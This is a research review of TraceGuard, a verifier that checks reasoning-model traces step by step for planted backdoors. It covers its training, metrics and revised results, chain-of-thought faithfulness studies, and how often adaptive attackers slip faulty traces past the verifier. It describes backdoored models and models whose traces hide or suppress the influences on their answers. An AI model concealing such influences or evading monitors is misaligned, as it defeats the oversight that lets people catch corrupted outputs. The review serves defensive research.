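Models trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and models trained on human-written steps got 22.3% wrong. The traces differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 14.0% of those from the best earlier model contained at least one mistake, and Uesato and colleagues reduced this to 3.4%. Step labels can't explain all of this improvement, because the 3.4% came from a model that had learned from human-written steps and then from a reward model trained on final answers. The equivalent model with step labels had a rate of 3.8%. This difference is too small to show which model was better, since the 3.4% could be anything from 0% to 6.8% depending on which annotator was right.

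Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels at OpenAI, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. Their labellers also stopped at the first wrong step. To score a whole solution, the reward model multiplies its estimates for the separate steps:

score = P(z₁ is correct) × P(z₂ is correct) × … × P(z_T is correct)

A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so five steps at 95% each give 77%. If one of the five gets only 10%, the score drops to 8%. The researchers had a model attempt each problem up to 1,860 times and kept the highest-scoring attempt, which was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems.

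To choose among several attempts, a verifier only has to score good ones higher than bad ones. A verifier that guards against backdoors usually receives one trace and has to accept or reject it, so it needs a cut-off score, and false alarms become a problem. It also has no correct answer to check against, whereas the annotators in the DeepMind study had a full correct solution and those at OpenAI had the correct final answer.

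The mistakes in both studies were also ordinary model errors. Lightman and colleagues came closest to simulating an attacker when they prioritised labelling wrong solutions that their current reward model had rated highly. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

Process reward models are now used to check steps, choose the best of several solutions, guide a search and supply rewards for reinforcement learning (*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, 2026). But Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that leading ones respond more to fluent writing than to sound logic, which makes them poor security tools.

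### Where TraceGuard sits

TraceGuard applies step-by-step checking to backdoors. Guo and colleagues published it in March 2026 and have since rewritten much of the paper, adding tests and adopting a stricter main measure.

TraceGuard is a verifier that sits between the reasoning model and whatever uses its output. After the model finishes, TraceGuard receives the question, the trace and the answer. It labels every step and then gives a verdict of "benign" or "backdoor", which other software can use to block the answer. Unlike Critical-CoT, TraceGuard doesn't retrain the reasoning model, so a customer can use it without access to the model's weights.

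In this design, only the verifier and the computer that runs it need to be trustworthy. An attacker may have corrupted the reasoning model, may control the question, and may send as many questions as they like to see which get through, but they can't read, change or poison the verifier.

That last assumption needs more support than it gets. The main TraceGuard verifier starts from Qwen3-4B, an open model that people download from the same public sites as the reasoning models they distrust. Running it on a secure local computer prevents tampering during use but doesn't remove a backdoor that was already in the weights. Using a separate verifier still makes an attack harder, because an attacker would have to compromise two models instead of one. A defender should therefore avoid getting both from the same supplier.

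### Traces written to order

Labelling every step of a solution by hand takes several times as much work as marking the answer. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), solutions in two standard test sets average 7.1 and 13.4 steps.

Guo and colleagues avoid most of this work by having frontier models, the most capable commercial ones, write the traces. The model is given a question and told either to solve it soundly or to commit a particular kind of fault, such as applying a rule that isn't in the question. Because the fault is deliberate, its position is known from the start. Two frontier models then judge the trace, and it enters the dataset only if they agree on the labels.

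Fallacy injections tend to corrupt late steps, while post-hoc attacks often take effect at the start. A verifier trained on such traces could score well by flagging the last few lines, without learning to recognise the faults. The pipeline therefore balances the positions of the faults.

As another precaution, according to the first version of the paper, the generator wrote one sound and one corrupted trace for each question in the second stage of training, in the same style and with similar vocabulary and length. A verifier can't tell them apart by tone or length, so it has to use the logic.

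### Two checks on each step

A step counts as supported only if it passes both of the verifier's checks. The local check requires the step to follow from the question and the earlier steps. The dependency check requires that the step not rely on anything already labelled unsupported.

In the earlier apple problem, a planted step turns 90 apples into 135. The trace might continue, "At $2 each, 135 apples cost $270," using the price given in the question. The multiplication is correct, so this line passes the local check, but it fails the dependency check because the 135 came from the planted step. If the next line repeats that each bag held 8 apples, it passes both checks because that fact comes from the question. A supported step can therefore appear after the point of fracture.

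The dependency check makes the whole audit sensitive to one early judgement. If the verifier accepts the planted step, there are no grounds for rejecting the later steps that build on it.

### Supervised training and the missing stamps

Training has two stages. In the first, the verifier learns by supervised fine-tuning to write out each step zₜ followed by its label vₜ, either "supported" or "unsupported". Training pushes down

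−Σ log P(zₜ, vₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the text that the verifier writes, so training doesn't reward it for memorising questions. The earlier labels appear after the vertical bar, which means the verifier considers its previous verdicts when it judges the next step. The dependency check needs those verdicts.

Guo and colleagues show how a verifier can fail after this stage. In their example, a problem about Lizette's stamps, the trace adds 125 to 813 instead of subtracting it. They report a score for each step, and a negative score means the verifier chose "supported".

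| Step | Correct label | First-stage label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lizette's count is L = 813 | Supported | Supported | −12.38 |
| 2. 813 = M + 125 | Supported | Supported | −10.27 |
| 3. Taking Lizette's total as the base, M = 813 + 125 | Unsupported | Supported | −1.35 |
| 4. M = 938 | Unsupported | Supported | −10.56 |

The verifier missed the attack completely. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the opening of step 3, which introduces the wrong operation with a phrase that sounds like careful reasoning.

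The verifier seems to have come fairly close to catching the mistake. If its scores measure the difference in log-probability between the two labels, as they appear to, it gave step 3 about a 21% chance of being unsupported. That chance fell to about 0.003% at step 4, where the verifier had already labelled the false equation as supported and had only a correct addition left to check. An operator who looked at the least certain step in a trace, as well as the labels, might have noticed this attack.

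The paper calls this kind of failure lexical overfitting and says that a verifier trained only on labelled examples learns which words go with which label instead of how to check the logic. In the first version of the paper, the first-stage verifier scored 99.3% Detection F1 on fallacy injections, but only 78.9% on latent attacks and 72.8% on post-hoc ones. Guo and colleagues took this as evidence that the verifier was detecting trigger words.

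Their own training data make that explanation doubtful. The 200 examples in the first stage contained only latent attacks, which the researchers chose because they had no telltale trigger phrases, so the verifier had none to memorise. Fallacy injections may be easier to catch because a rule that comes from nowhere looks odd to any careful reader, while the stamp mistake is a wrong sign with no odd phrase or unexplained rule.

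### Reinforcement learning with four rewards

In the second stage, the verifier audits the same trace eight times and receives a reward for each audit. Training makes the better audits more likely, with the group-relative method that DeepSeek-R1 used. It also penalises the verifier for drifting too far from the model produced by the first stage. The total reward is

R = r(format) + r(verdict) + 2 r(steps) + r(consistency)

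so the step reward counts double.

| Reward | What it checks | Listed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether every step has a label in the required layout | 2 for a format error |
| Verdict | Whether the trace as a whole is benign or backdoored | – |
| Steps | Whether the verifier flagged the right steps | 2 for each missed step, 2 for each false flag |
| Consistency | Whether the verdict agrees with the step labels | 2 for a contradiction |

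The format reward matters because other software has to read the audit. The consistency reward discourages a verifier from marking every step as supported and then reporting a backdoor, or the reverse. It would not have helped with the stamps, because four "supported" labels are consistent with a verdict of "benign".

The step reward compares K_gold, the set of steps that really are bad, with K_pred, the set that the verifier flags:

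r(steps) = α_tp × (bad steps flagged) − α_fn × (bad steps missed) − α_fp × (good steps flagged)

Suppose a trace has six steps, and steps 3, 4 and 5 are bad. The verifier flags 3, 5 and 6. It has found two bad steps, missed step 4 and wrongly flagged step 6. With both penalties set at 2, the reward is

r(steps) = 2α_tp − 2 − 2 = 2α_tp − 4

The paper's list of settings gives no value for α_tp, the credit for a correct flag. If α_tp is 1, the audit scores −2, which becomes −4 in the total. The table compares this audit with three others on the same trace.

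| Steps flagged | Step reward | Value if α_tp = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3α_tp | 3 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 2α_tp − 4 | −2 |
| All six | 3α_tp − 6 | −3 |
| None | −6 | −6 |

The step reward gives the first three audits different scores, whereas a reward based only on the verdict would score them equally, because all three lead to the correct verdict, "backdoor". Flagging every step is also a bad general policy, because it would score −12 on a sound six-step trace, while flagging nothing would score 0.

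The missing coefficient affects how cautious the verifier becomes. Suppose the verifier thinks a step has a probability p of being bad. Flagging it earns pα_tp − 2(1 − p) on average, and leaving it alone earns −2p. Considering only this reward, flagging pays when

p > 2 / (4 + α_tp)

When α_tp is 1, the cut-off is 40%, so the verifier does better by flagging some steps that it rates as probably sound, even though the two penalties are equal. Raising α_tp to 4 would lower the cut-off to 25% and cause more false alarms. By this calculation, the verifier would still have missed the third step of the stamp trace, which it put at roughly 21%, unless training also raised that estimate.

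The first version of the paper describes the verdict reward as harsher on missed backdoors than on false alarms, but the only penalties given in the settings for these two errors are equal.

After reinforcement learning, that version's detection F1 rose from 78.9% to 89.7% on latent attacks and from 72.8% to 94.8% on post-hoc ones. But this stage also added 800 examples from three other collections, covering general knowledge, algebra and family relationships. The first stage had used 200 examples from a single collection of common-sense questions. Some or all of the improvement could have come from the more varied data. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running supervised fine-tuning on all 1,000 examples and comparing the result.

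### Three ways to score an audit

The audit that flags steps 3, 5 and 6 gets very different marks under the paper's three measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Result for this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Process F1 | Each step label | 67% |
| Point-of-Fracture F1 | The first step flagged | Correct |
| Detection F1 | The verdict and every step label together | Wrong |

Process F1 is 67% because two of the verifier's three flags are right and it found two of the three bad steps. The audit identified the point of fracture exactly, since step 3 is both the first bad step and the first one flagged. The audit gets no credit under Detection F1 because two of the six labels are wrong.

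Detection F1 excludes lucky guesses, in which a verifier reports a backdoor for the wrong reason. Such a verifier would pass a simpler test but might fail as soon as the attack changed. However, the metric also turns small differences in step accuracy into large differences in the final score. If errors were independent, a verifier that labelled each step correctly 83% of the time would get all six labels right on only 33% of traces, while one that was right 99% of the time would do so on 94%. A verifier with a Detection F1 of 33% could therefore still block many of the traces it should.

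The measure is also harder to meet on longer traces. At 99% accuracy per step, a verifier would label every step of a hundred-step trace correctly only 37% of the time. The full traces that Guo and colleagues print have four to six steps, and the first training stage cut off examples at 4,096 tokens, a length that reasoning models often exceed on a single hard problem.

### What the trained verifier achieved

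The trained version of Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, averages a Detection F1 of 93.5% across the three attack families. The table compares it with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.6-Terra. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, below the flagship, Sol.

| Verifier | Latent | Fallacy injection | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 32.2% | 42.2% | 40.1% |
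| GPT-OSS-20B, adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny prompt | 76.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 91.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra with instructions | 99.6% or more | 99.6% or more | 99.6% or more |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that the small trained model beats an untrained one five times its size, by about 55 points on average. The scrutiny prompt alone closes roughly 41 of those points. Without it, an untrained model may, for example, accept a correct addition that it should reject because an earlier line was wrong. The comparison with the scrutiny prompt is fairer, and the trained verifier still leads by about 14 points, a good result for a model small enough to run on one graphics card.

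The trained 4B verifier is less accurate than Terra on latent attacks. It falls 9 points short of a perfect score, while Terra falls short by at most 0.4. An organisation that is free to send its traces to OpenAI would therefore get better detection from Terra, a mid-priced general model, with written instructions.

The false positive rate fell by less than a quarter during training, from 9.1% to 7.0%, which still leaves about one clean trace in 14 wrongly flagged. The 7.0% matches the paper's results for arithmetic, so the rate may differ on other subjects.

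A larger verifier doesn't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. In the first version of the paper, the trained Qwen3-4B judged 96.9% of clean traces correctly, compared with 72.3% for a trained GPT-OSS-20B, which was better at catching latent attacks. An operator who compared them only on corrupted traces could easily pick the one that blocks more than a quarter of clean traces.

### How the results changed

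Several results in the first version look quite different from the latest ones. These were the original Detection F1 scores:

| Verifier | Latent | Fallacy injection | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 63.5% | 79.9% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Chain-of-Scrutiny prompt | 84.9% | 94.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 89.7% | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

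The trained verifier's scores changed little, except for a drop of about 5 points on fallacy injections. The untrained 20B model's scores fell by 16 to 38 points, at least partly because of the new scoring rule. Originally, a verifier got credit for a corrupted trace if it gave the right verdict and found the point of fracture, but now it has to label every step correctly. The stricter rule lowers the scores of a model that hasn't learned the labelling conventions much more than those of a model trained on them, so part of TraceGuard's larger lead comes from the change in scoring.

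The scrutiny prompt's score on post-hoc attacks instead rose from 22.1% to 81.1%. A stricter measure can't explain a rise of that size, so the traces, the prompt or both must have changed. Guo and colleagues had concluded from the original result that more capable models are more easily persuaded by invented justifications. In the latest version, the prompted 20B model handles post-hoc attacks better than any other kind, so that conclusion now has little support.

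The first version also reported a score of zero for Llama Guard, a filter from Meta that sorts text into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard doesn't label reasoning steps, so it could not have scored above zero on a measure that requires identifying the faulty step. It is also designed to detect dangerous content, not to check arithmetic such as 813 + 125.

### Who wrote the test?

Frontier models wrote both the training and test traces on request, and none of the test traces came from a backdoored model. TraceGuard's results therefore measure how well it finds faults that a language model was asked to insert, not how well it recognises the output of a model attacked with BadChain, DarkMind or poisoned weights.

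The difference could matter because a model told to plant a fault may make it too obvious. In the problem about workers A and B, the false step begins with the stated assumption that the last ten days can be treated as if both were working. In the problem about paper files, the false step also opens with the word "assume". A verifier could do well on such traces by learning to flag stated assumptions. The stamp trace, which the first-stage verifier missed, has no such stated assumption.

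A better test would be to backdoor several models using other researchers' published methods, collect the models' traces on triggered and clean questions, and have people mark the first unsupported step in each. The labels would be expensive, but a few hundred traces would be enough to reveal a large drop in performance.

The test also probably favours GPT-5.6-Terra, which generated some of the paper's traces and so may have had an advantage in spotting the kinds of faults it produces itself. This problem was more serious in the first version, where GPT-5.2 was both the main source of the traces and the model that Guo and colleagues presented as the upper limit on performance.

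The two judges add to Terra's advantage, because traces on which frontier models disagree never reach the test, and these are likely to be the hardest. A score of 99.6% on the remaining traces partly measures how often one frontier model agrees with others. Scoring Terra only on traces it didn't write, with labels made by people, would better show its real lead. That lead might shrink, but nothing in the results suggests that the trained verifier would overtake Terra. The verifier also learned from frontier models' traces and labels, so it too could lose accuracy on unfamiliar material.

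### Privacy, cost and speed

The remaining argument for the small verifier is therefore that an organisation can run it on its own computers, which keeps reasoning traces in-house. A hospital or bank may not be allowed to send these traces to an outside company, because they can contain patients' details or customers' accounts.

This advantage depends on where the reasoning model runs. If the organisation also runs that model itself, local checking keeps all the data inside the organisation. But TraceGuard is also meant for models that customers reach through another company's interface, and that company already has both the question and the trace. A cloud verifier would share them with a second company only if a different company ran it. Using the same company for both models would make the check less independent.

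Cost is a smaller consideration. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists Terra at $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million tokens written since July 30, 2026. If a trace and its instructions take up 2,000 tokens and the audit 1,000, each check costs 1.6 cents, or $1,600 for 100,000 traces. A busy service would notice that expense, but a firm that checks a few hundred contracts a week would pay very little. The local verifier has no fee per check, but somebody has to buy or rent the hardware.

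Guo and colleagues report that the local verifier produces its first token 14 to 22 times sooner than the cloud model, based on more than 1,200 measurements. In the paper's first version, they claimed a 211-fold advantage, with 3.4 milliseconds on a powerful server card against about 720 for the cloud. They also put the verifier's memory use at 1.89 GB, which can't be right, because its 4 billion weights alone take up about 8 GB at two bytes each.

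Latency should also be measured to the last token rather than the first, because the application needs the verdict, and TraceGuard gives it only after writing out the steps with their labels. In the first version, the local verifier generated 293 tokens per second and the cloud model 42.5. At those speeds, a 1,000-token audit would take about 3.4 seconds locally and 24 seconds in the cloud, including the initial delay, which would make the local verifier about seven times as fast.

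Saving 20 seconds per answer matters in a live conversation, but much less in an overnight review of contracts. Even in conversation, the user must also wait for the reasoning model, because the verifier can't start until it has finished. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens at the cloud model's speed needs almost two minutes, so the user would wait about two minutes in total with the local verifier and about two and a half with the cloud one.

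## The assumptions behind checking the reasoning

A step-by-step verifier such as TraceGuard protects people from a reasoning backdoor only if five things are true:

1. The defender can read the model's full trace.
2. The harm passes through the trace.
3. The corrupted step is recognisably unsupported.
4. The verifier works as well on new attacks, subjects and models as it did in tests.
5. The false alarms are few enough to deal with.

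### Can the defender read the full trace?

Some attacks, such as BoT, remove the trace, but an operator can easily notice that it is missing. More often, the provider withholds the trace for ordinary business reasons. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that competitors could train their own models on raw traces, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore propose giving access to raw traces only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw traces from developers for a risk assessment. Such access helps outsiders judge a model in general, but it doesn't let a bank check each answer as it arrives.

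A customer might receive a summary of the trace, but a summary is poorly suited to step-by-step checking. A model that condenses forty steps into five could drop the planted step, and the verifier could then miss the fault. It could also leave a gap between two sound steps, which the verifier could report as a fault that isn't in the full trace.

Even a full trace may contain less of the reasoning than it used to. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, Astra can also do a much wider range of tasks without writing any trace. Press reports attribute this to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed that design. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its traces are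 still legible. If a model carries out a planted calculation internally, a verifier has no step to label. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that TraceGuard can't check computation that the trace omits or misrepresents.

The assumption is most likely to hold for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because they can record everything the model writes. Outsiders can also tamper with these models most easily, since many of the fine-tuning attacks reach their victims through public downloads. The provider of a hosted model could run the verifier itself. This would help if the provider had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, but it wouldn't protect customers from a dishonest provider.

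### Does the harm pass through the trace?

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check the trace for an acknowledgement of the hint. Like a trigger, a hint is a part of the input that changes the answer, but nobody has trained the model to respond to it.

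Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found an average rate of 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. Readers therefore need the details of the test to interpret a faithfulness score.

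The rate also depended on the kind of hint.

| What the hint gave as the source of the wrong answer | Times a model switched to it | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

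The lowest rate may be partly an artefact of counting switches that the hint didn't cause. In another version of the test, Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, without adding text, and models switched to it 186 times. If roughly that many switches in each row happened by chance, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, and there would have been no influence to acknowledge in those traces. Leaving them out would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

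Traces were still far more informative than answers. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers, and for GPT-OSS-120B in 93.0% of traces and no answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that the models were instructed to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss anything else.

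Training a model to reason also seems to make its stated reasoning more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models did. The paper suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage this.

Process checking doesn't require the trace to mention the trigger. Suppose a trigger pushes a model towards option C when the question supports only option B. If the trace's steps lead from the question to C, at least one must be unsupported, because no series of sound steps leads there. An unfaithful trace can therefore omit the cause of an error but still contain the faulty step. This argument fails if the question has no single right answer, or if the trace doesn't lead to the answer the model gives.

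### When the decision comes before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to use an outside tool, such as a search engine. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the model towards the opposite decision changed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the model's written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

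This is close to what a post-hoc backdoor does, since an outside influence changes the decision and the model writes reasons to match. A verifier can still check the invented reasons, but many decisions of this kind are matters of judgement, and a model can often justify either choice without writing anything false.

How often the answer comes before the reasoning depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to track when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on their answers. At each point in a trace, one method predicted the final answer from the model's internal activity, another made the model answer immediately, and a third had a separate model read the trace so far and identify the answer reached, if any.

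On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the first two methods were accurate from early in the trace, well before the reader could predict the answer. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the internal prediction and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

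Stopping a model as soon as its answer was settled cut its token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the trace on an easy question therefore has little effect on the answer. On a hard question the model needs its written steps, so an attacker is more likely to have to corrupt those steps to corrupt the answer. Process checking should therefore work best on hard questions, where people most need the reasoning, although nobody seems to have tested this with backdoored models.

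### Do backdoored models reveal their triggers?

A defender could ask a backdoored model to describe its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* tested how well this works for five types of backdoor. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored at most 0.008 out of 1 for describing the trigger. Reinforcement learning designed to teach this skill raised the scores to between 0.54 and 1.

*Thought Crime*, a 2025 paper by Chua, Betley and colleagues, reports more encouraging results. Backdoored reasoning models could often describe and explain their triggers, although some traces from the paper's harmful models contained innocent-sounding justifications instead. Searching traces for remarks about a trigger is useful, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is clean.

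### When the answer departs from the trace

*MirageBackdoor* shows that sound reasoning can precede a planted wrong answer, so the natural check is to compare the answer with the last step of the reasoning trace.

Comparing the trace with the answer is simple when the answer is a number or one of four options. It is harder when the answer is an essay or a computer program, which contains much that the trace never mentions. A mismatch also doesn't prove that someone planted the answer. In the experiments on decomposed poison, the answer often didn't follow the corrupted reasoning, so a mismatch sometimes meant that the answer was right and the trace was wrong.

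General monitoring of the trace is a poor substitute for the comparison. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark on which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the reasoning.

A good faithfulness score can't replace a detection test either. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show this with two case studies on open-weight reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In one, about security vulnerabilities, they found evidence that the models represented the relevant information internally and that it influenced their output. But a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common category. In the other, models received a hint attributed to an authority. The monitor distinguished changed answers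 from unchanged ones, even though seven analyses failed to isolate a compact internal mechanism behind the change. Defenders therefore need to test a verifier on backdoors to know whether it catches them.

### Would the corrupted step look unsupported?

Faulty steps can be hard to recognise even when nobody has tried to disguise them. The artificial mathematics problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* come with a complete map of which quantity depends on which, so a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. The table groups the invalid traces that led to correct answers by whether the fault is visible from the trace alone.

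| Operations needed | Invalid traces with correct answers | Fault visible in the trace alone | Fault visible only by comparison with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 20 | 256 | 56 | 200 |
| 23 | 750 | 366 | 384 |

None of the 1,026 traces contained an arithmetic error. Almost all the faults in the last column came from steps that used the wrong quantities. In one problem, the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. If a step adds the manatees when it should add the glands, it still gets the right total, and a reader can find the error only by checking the step against what the problem asked for.

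TraceGuard receives the question as well as the trace, so it could in principle catch such a step. But it has to work out the dependencies from the wording, while the program has a map of them. The program, however, doesn't check which operation combines two quantities, so it would accept the step in the stamp problem that adds 125 instead of subtracting it. The models in this study had only 124 million weights, so the rates may be very different for large models.

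Reasoning that is valid but one-sided would be even harder to catch. Suppose a company asks a model to choose among three suppliers, and a backdoor biases the model towards supplier C. The trace includes the facts that A often delivers late, B is expensive and C has a good safety record, but omits that C was fined for fraud last year. The model then recommends C. Every statement in the trace is true, and the recommendation follows from them.

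Under Guo and colleagues' definition, this trace may have no point of fracture, because the definition covers the steps a model writes, not those it omits. A verifier with the same documents might detect the missing fine and rate the recommendation as poorly supported, but the labelling rule does not require it to check for omissions.

This is an inference, because there seem to be no published tests of a step-by-step verifier on valid but biased traces. The TraceGuard tests cover common sense, arithmetic and symbolic problems. The nearest evidence comes from Chaudhari and colleagues, who tried to filter poisoned training data but missed most of the traces with advertising blended into chemistry problems. A planted VPN recommendation would probably be even harder to recognise in a reply to a question about online privacy.

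A better test for this kind of bias would be to change the input and compare the results, for example by swapping the suppliers' names while keeping all the facts in place. If the model still recommends the supplier called C, the name is driving the choice, however reasonable the trace looks. This requires extra runs, but it doesn't depend on finding a bad step in the trace.

### Does the verifier work on new kinds of attack?

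To test whether TraceGuard can recognise unfamiliar attacks, Guo and colleagues trained verifiers on 4,000 traces that were either clean or contained latent attacks. They then tested these verifiers on fallacy injections and post-hoc attacks as well as latent attacks. The table compares their Detection F1 with that of verifiers trained on all three attack families.

| Verifier | Fallacy injection, trained on all families | Fallacy injection, trained on latent only | Post-hoc, trained on all families | Post-hoc, trained on latent only |
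|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8% | 80.1% | 86.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.4% | 93.1% | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.9% | 86.7% | 93.6% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.8% | 93.5% | 97.3% | 93.5% |

Qwen3-4B lost barely a point on either unfamiliar attack family. Without training, it scored 69.1% on fallacy injections and 60.8% on post-hoc attacks, so learning to recognise latent attacks clearly helped with the other two. This is good evidence that the verifier learned something more general than the signs of one attack.

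But the families may not be very different for a verifier. They differ in how the corruption arises, which the verifier can't observe, and in every case it has to find a step that doesn't follow. Latent attacks also seem to be the hardest of the three, since all four verifiers scored lower on them even when trained only on those attacks. Generalizing from a hard family to easier ones is a less demanding test than the reverse. A verifier trained only on fallacy injections might do much worse on latent attacks, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

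### New subjects and new writers

Changing the subject caused much larger losses. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained verifiers only on common-sense questions, then tested them on arithmetic and on symbolic problems, which involve manipulating symbols according to rules. The numbers in brackets are the percentage-point changes from training on all subjects.

| Verifier | Common sense | Arithmetic | Symbolic |
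|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.6% (+0.6) | 75.6% (−13.7) | 73.3% (−18.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.5% (+0.2) | 89.5% (−7.4) | 48.5% (−48.4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.3% (+1.8) | 73.8% (−19.0) | 70.5% (−22.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.4% (−29.5) | 69.7% (−27.1) | 85.2% (−11.5) |

Qwen3-4B, which performed best against new attacks, lost 48.4 points on symbolic problems. Its false positive rate there was only 8.7%, so most of the loss must have come from faults it missed. An operator watching for a rise in false alarms would have had little warning that the verifier had stopped working.

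GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, lost the most on common sense, the only subject it had trained on, where its false positive rate reached 19.2%. Unfamiliarity with the subject can't explain that result, so the narrower training must have harmed the model in some other way, perhaps by giving it too little variety to learn when a step is acceptable.

One precaution is to train the verifier on as many subjects as possible, as the main version of TraceGuard does, but no training set will cover everything people ask a reasoning model. A law firm or hospital should test the verifier on a few hundred labelled traces from its own work before relying on it, because good scores on school mathematics are weak evidence that it can judge reasoning about contracts or diagnoses.

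The model that writes the traces also matters. Guo and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B on 2,000 traces each and tested them on traces from Qwen-Plus, a model whose traces none of them had trained on.

| Source of training traces | Detection F1 on GPT-5.6-Terra's traces | Detection F1 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's traces | Detection F1 on Qwen-Plus's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 82.5% | 74.5% | 72.4% |
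| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.5% | 81.0% | 68.9% |
| Half from each | 79.0% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

A verifier trained on traces from one model scores 6 to 12 points lower on traces from another. Training it on a mix of two sources slightly lowers its score on familiar traces but gives the best result on unfamiliar ones. The drop could well be larger on traces from a model with a real backdoor.

### What happens when the attacker adapts?

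An attacker who can see a verifier's verdicts may be able to learn from them. Guo and colleagues simulated an attacker who had 20 attempts to get each corrupted trace accepted. They measured survival, the share of traces for which the verifier never accepted a version that still contained the attack.

| Verifier | Survival without training | Survival with TraceGuard training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 73.3% |
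| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0% | 62.1% |

Training makes the verifier much harder to fool, but attackers still beat the trained verifier in more than a quarter of the contests. The starting traces also favoured the defender, because the researchers used only those on which both the trained and untrained verifiers had initially labelled every step correctly. Attackers would presumably succeed more often with traces that are harder to label correctly.

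Attackers may also need only one success. If an attacker could start from three different traces with independent results, they would have about a 61% chance of beating the trained Qwen3-4B at least once. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how often one user can submit similar questions and not revealing why a request was blocked.

A further test gave the attacker read access to the verifier's internals, but the success rate was only 1.1% to 2.2%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well as one with less, so the attack method was probably poorly suited to the task. The 73.3% figure is the better guide to the verifier's robustness, and a more capable attacker might lower it.

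### Are the false alarms tolerable?

Suppose a service produces 100,000 traces, of which a backdoor has corrupted 100. Assume that the verifier catches 95% of the corrupted traces, and that its false positive rate is the 7.0% reported for the trained Qwen3-4B:

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.07 × 99,900 = 6,993

Only 95 of the 7,088 alarms, about one in 75, are real. The table shows how that share changes with the number of corrupted traces.

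| Corrupted traces in 100,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 6,993 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 6,930 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 6,300 | 60% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 3,500 | 93% |

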